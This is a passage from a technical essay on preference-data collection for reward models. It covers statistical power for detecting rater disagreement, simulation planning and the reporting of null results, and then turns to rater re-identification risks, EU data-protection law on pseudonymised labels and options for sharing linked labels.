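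The limits below use the earlier approximations for repeats and type effects, with a 5% false-positive rate. The limits for ρ and for a known direction assume 80% power. The last column gives the threshold above which combining evidence across the whole pool starts to work.

| Labels per rater | Pool size | Distinct comparisons | Smallest ρ | Smallest δ, known direction | Threshold δ, unknown direction |
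|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 own | None | 20,000 | Can't test | 0.05 | Can't test |
| 90 own, 8 shared, 2 repeats | 32 | 18,032 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 70 own, 25 shared, 5 repeats | 500 | 14,500 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 70 own, 25 shared, 5 repeats | 100 | 14,100 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The 1,000 repeated pairs can detect an average ρ as small as about 0.08. On evenly split comparisons, this means raters contradict themselves 46% of the time and disagree with each other 50% of the time. Two equally common types of rater would produce this result if one type chose a given response 64% of the time and the other chose it 36% of the time. If a fifth of the raters didn't return for the second session, the smallest detectable ρ would rise only to 0.09.

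The figures for a known direction assume that the two options in every comparison differ in the feature being tested. If they differ in only a fifth of comparisons, the limit rises from 0.05 to about 0.11. When the direction is unknown, it is safer to plan for a δ about 30% above the threshold, as the crowdsourcing experiment by Karger and colleagues suggested. That gives a δ of 0.22 for the pool of 100 and 0.34 for the pool of 500.

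The smaller pool is more sensitive because 50 raters judge each comparison instead of ten. This also reduces the margin of error for opinion on each comparison from 31 percentage points to 14. The larger pool covers more topics, but 100 comparisons are usually enough to include some that divide people. The main weakness of the lighter design is that a random pool of 32 has a 19% chance of containing no such comparisons if one in 20 divides people.

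For a developer whose main aim is detection, I would choose the pool of 100.

### The effect on the reward model

The design with the smaller pool leaves 14,100 distinct comparisons to train on instead of 20,000, a loss of about half a doubling. At the gains per doubling that Shen and colleagues report, the reward model would lose between 0.6% and 2.4% of its accuracy with this design, and between 0.2% and 0.7% with the lighter one.

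These estimates assume that the extra labels on pool comparisons add nothing to training, which is pessimistic. But the evidence is indirect, because it comes from experiments that varied dataset size, not from a comparison of these designs. Gains per doubling may also be larger in small datasets than in large ones.

Before collecting anything, a developer can check the loss in accuracy on existing data by training one reward model on 20,000 old comparisons and another on a random 14,100 of them, then testing both on comparisons that neither has seen. If the loss is too large, the developer can use the lighter design or buy 5,900 more labels, for about $2,950, to restore the full 20,000 distinct comparisons.

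Training on the pool carelessly could do more harm. Its labels and the repeats make up 30% of the records but cover only 100 comparisons, so the model might overfit to those comparisons. The developer could instead train on one record per pool comparison, using the share of raters who chose each response as the target.

Another option is to keep the pool out of training and use it as the test set. If the developer would otherwise have set aside 2,000 comparisons for testing, the training data shrinks from 18,000 comparisons to 14,000, and the estimated loss falls to between 0.4% and 1.7%. The larger pool is better for this purpose because a reward model's accuracy has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points on 500 comparisons and 9 on 100.

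### Planning by simulation

The formulas assume equal workloads, complete data and independent answers. A simulation can relax all three assumptions, and it works for tests that have no formula.

1. Choose the smallest difference that would change a decision. For example, a company might decide to personalise its chatbot if two equal types split 60–40 in opposite directions on half of all comparisons.
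2. Create simulated raters with that difference. Assign each rater to a type at random. For each comparison, draw how popular response A is overall, whether the comparison divides the types and which response each type favours. Then generate labels for the planned design, including the repeats.
3. Add realistic problems, such as raters who quit before the second session, raters who click at random and repeats that raters answer from memory.
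4. Apply the planned test and record whether it finds a difference.
5. Do this 1,000 times with new simulated data. The share of runs that find a difference is the power. If it is near 80%, its margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points.
6. Remove the difference between types but keep the other problems, and run everything again. If the test now finds a difference in clearly more than 5% of runs, one of those problems can pass for a difference in taste.
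7. Vary the number of raters, the size of the pool and the number of repeats to find the cheapest design with at least 80% power.

In this example, the approximate formulas give an average ρ of only 0.02 for a δ of 0.2 on half the comparisons, and 1,000 repeated pairs would detect that about 16% of the time. With a pool of 100, the threshold for an unknown direction rises from 0.17 to 0.24, so that test would probably fail too. But if the company can measure what divides the types, such as length, it can detect a δ as small as 0.07. Measuring plausible features would help more than buying a few hundred extra repeats.

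Removing the difference in step 6 can reveal that the planned test produces too many false positives. Suppose raters have no lasting preferences but copy a remembered answer on 5% of repeats, which makes ρ equal to 0.05. With 1,000 pairs, a test of whether ρ is above zero would still report a difference in nearly half the runs. The developer could instead test whether ρ is above 0.05, but this raises the smallest detectable ρ from 0.08 to about 0.13.

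A pilot can supply realistic inputs for the simulation. It shows how lopsided the comparisons are, how long labelling takes, how many raters return and whether they recognise the repeats. Inel and colleagues recommend running a series of pilots and checking for raters' biases between them.

A pilot is usually too small to estimate ρ precisely. Twenty raters with five repeats each supply 100 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.2. A developer who planned the main study around that estimate could easily collect far too few labels, so it is better to size the study to detect the smallest difference that matters.

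Inel and colleagues use the term "power analysis" for a different calculation. They repeatedly draw groups of raters from existing labels and look for the group size at which the agreement score stops fluctuating much. This was 6 to 14 raters for judging which concepts were relevant to a news video and 85 to 95 for sorting tweets about disasters, even though people agreed more about the tweets. An agreement score can be stable whether raters waver or hold fixed opposing views, so this method can't replace simulating the detection test.

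The developer should write down the test before anyone looks at the main labels. The plan should specify which features to test, how to code the labels, and when to exclude a rater. Otherwise an analyst could try many features and report the one that happened to give a significant result.

If the plan includes three tests, such as one each for repeats, known features and an unknown direction, the developer can divide the 5% false-positive rate equally among them. This raises the smallest detectable ρ only from 0.08 to about 0.09. If there are several known features, the developer has to divide their third of the rate among them.

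### Reporting a null result

Suppose the 1,000 pairs give an estimated ρ of 0.02 and the test is not significant. A good report would include the estimate, its 95% confidence interval of −0.04 to 0.08, and the test's 80% power to detect a ρ of 0.08. Writing "We found no differences between raters" instead would be misleading. The report would also include the numbers of raters, comparisons and repeats, the delay between the two labels, and how the developer chose the raters and prompts.

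Readers can judge the result better if the report also shows the power for smaller differences:

| True average ρ | Chance of detection with 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 24% |
| 0.05 | 47% |
| 0.08 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 94% |

Whether this null result is reassuring depends on the smallest ρ that would justify personalisation. If the developer set that threshold at 0.1 in advance, the result is reassuring, because the confidence interval excludes values that large. If the threshold was 0.05, the study is inconclusive and the developer needs more pairs.

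The developer should calculate power from the difference chosen before the study, not from the observed estimate. Using the observed 0.02 as the true value gives a power of 16%, but this is only another way of saying that the result wasn't significant.

A low average can also hide a small group with strong preferences. On evenly split comparisons, a tenth of raters would have to choose a response 47 percentage points less often than everyone else for ρ to reach 0.08. If 5% of raters never chose the response, ρ would reach only 0.05, and the test would miss that group about half the time.

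Differences may also be concentrated in a few comparisons. If ρ were 0.6 on five of the 100 pool comparisons and zero on the rest, the average would be 0.03, and the pooled test would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Teams that report a null result from the pooled test should therefore state that it concerns the average over comparisons.

Each test needs its own detection limit. A developer who finds no difference in length preferences, with a δ limit of 0.05, could still miss a difference in humour preferences that nobody measured. The unknown-direction test covers more kinds of difference but is much less sensitive.

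### Can outsiders identify the raters?

The codes that link a person's labels also make that person easier to identify. This is the main objection to publishing them, and it has a well-known precedent.

Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, identifies workers to their employers by a 14-character code. In 2013, Matt Lease and colleagues at several US universities announced that Amazon used the same code for a person's other activity on its site. A web search for the code often revealed the worker's product reviews and wish lists, and often a name and picture (UT Austin News, *Amazon's Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All*, 2013). Lease warned in *Mechanical Turk is not anonymous* (2013) that this could affect how US universities oversee research on the platform.

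Developers can easily publish worker IDs by accident. Iowa State University's *MTurk guidance* notes that Mechanical Turk automatically attaches these IDs to survey responses because employers need them to approve work and pay people. CloudResearch's *Anonymize Mechanical Turk Worker IDs* describes a feature that replaces them with encrypted codes in downloaded files.

A developer can generate a random code for each rater and use new codes for every dataset. If two releases shared codes, anyone who identified a rater in one could read their labels in the other. Publishing a standard hash, which scrambles each worker's ID using a public formula, isn't safe. Mechanical Turk had about 500,000 workers in 2013, and someone with a list of their IDs could hash them all in seconds and look for matches.

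New codes don't protect a rater's identity if someone can recognise the rater from the labels. In the 20,000-label design, only one person labels each of the 14,000 unshared comparisons. If a rater posts a screenshot of one of these comparisons, anybody with the dataset can find that rater's code and read their other 99 labels, some of which may suggest the rater's religion or politics.

Other columns could also help identify raters. Someone could match exact times with a rater's posts or work records, so a public file should give the order of the sessions instead. Prompts that raters wrote may mention an employer or a home town, so the developer needs to check them before release.

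Demographic details pose the greatest problem for small groups. The sentiment dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed has 1,481 raters, but only two were Middle Eastern and one was non-binary. They left such groups out of their analysis because they had too little data. Anyone who knew that a non-binary acquaintance had taken part could find that person's labels from the gender column alone. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend releasing demographics only when the developer can do so responsibly.

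### European law on pseudonymised labels

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data is information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Replacing names with codes makes data pseudonymous, but the data may still be personal.

A case about a failed Spanish bank clarified when coded data counts as personal data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors and sent some to the consulting firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names. Some of these people complained that the SRB hadn't told them it would share their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions' handling of personal data, found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court.

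The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) makes three points that matter for preference data:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who expressed it, without any further analysis of its content, purpose or effect.
- Pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for everyone. It may be anonymous for a recipient who can't identify the people.
- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the organisation that collects it can identify them at the time. It applies even if the data is anonymous for the recipient.

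The case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, and the Court sent it back to a lower court. But the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, applies the same reasoning to the GDPR. Preference labels express raters' opinions, so a developer who can match codes to people should treat the labels as personal data. The developer should also tell raters before they start that outside researchers may receive their labels. A company adding rater codes to an old dataset may never have told its raters this.

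The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft published for consultation in July, explain that whether labels are personal data depends on who receives them. If a developer hires a company to analyse labels on its behalf, the labels are personal data for that company whenever they are personal data for the developer. The same labels may be anonymous for an independent research institute that chooses its own questions, if the institute can't reasonably identify anyone.

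A publicly released dataset is harder to justify as anonymous, because the developer has to consider everyone who might obtain the file. The EDPB cites a ruling about a press release, in which the court considered what investigative journalists could find out. The draft also warns that detailed records about individuals are easier to identify than less detailed data. A hundred labels under one code are such a record. Under the draft, a dataset that allows someone to isolate a person's record needs further analysis before its holder can call it anonymous.

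The law may still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that national governments agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

Consent forms can allow for research that nobody has planned yet. According to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*, the European Data Protection Board's guidance for scientific research lets organisations combine broad consent with separate requests for particular projects once their purposes are known. That would suit preference data, since new tests for hidden context may appear after collection. The guidance also covers the right to have personal data erased.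 Before raters agree, they should be told that a developer who keeps the list of codes can find and delete their labels on request, but can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

### Ways to share linked labels

Outsiders don't need the whole dataset with rater codes to run useful tests. For the design with a pool of 100, the developer could choose among these forms of release:

| Release | What outsiders can test | Main drawback |
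|---|---|---|
| Repeated pairs, each with its own tag, plus uncoded pool labels | ρ of about 0.08 | No test of whether opinions on different comparisons are related |
| Rater codes on pool labels only | Also δ of about 0.10 for a known direction and 0.17–0.22 for an unknown one | Someone who knows which comparisons a rater saw may identify the code |
| Rater codes on all labels, for approved researchers | Also δ of about 0.05 for a known direction | Applications take time, and files can leak |
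| Results of tests that the developer runs | Any test the developer agrees to run | Outsiders have to trust the developer |

Tagged pairs reveal very little about anyone. Each rater's five pairs have five unrelated tags, so nobody can link the pairs into a profile. I see little reason to withhold them from publication.

Restricting codes to the pool removes the danger posed by the screenshot, because 50 people answered each pool comparison. But each rater saw a random quarter of the pool, so someone who knew five of the comparisons a rater had seen could usually pick out that rater's code. Giving every rater the same 25 comparisons would prevent this, but it would limit the results to those comparisons, and someone who knew enough of a rater's answers might still identify the rater.

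If demographics are important, the developer can publish broad categories and merge those with few members. But this makes small groups harder to study, and a standard reward model may serve their preferences worst. Controlled access is a better solution for these groups. Approved researchers could work with the detailed data on the developer's servers and take away only summary results, after a check that no group in the results is too small.

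A developer that won't share individual labels can still run tests for outside researchers. The researchers would submit their code, and the developer would run it and publish the result whatever the outcome. The result would be more credible if the developer also let an independent auditor run the same code on the original records. The developer could also provide simulated data in the same format, so that researchers can check their code and the test's power beforehand.

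### What laboratories have adopted

Recent public datasets follow parts of this protocol. Nvidia's HelpSteer3, released in 2025, has overlap between raters but no rater codes. Meta's Community Alignment has both. Zhang, Milli and colleagues list the overlap and the many conversations per rater among the dataset's main design features, because they help with research on differing preferences and personalisation.

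At least 11% of Community Alignment's labels went to prompts that ten or more people answered, and the shared pool in OpenAI's summarisation data made up a similar proportion. A shared pool is therefore practical at a large scale, though the 25% proposed here is higher than the proportion in either dataset.

The major public datasets still lack planned repeats, which would have required few extra labels. For Community Alignment, 1,000 repeated choices would have added about 0.4% to the 233,319 labels that Meta collected.
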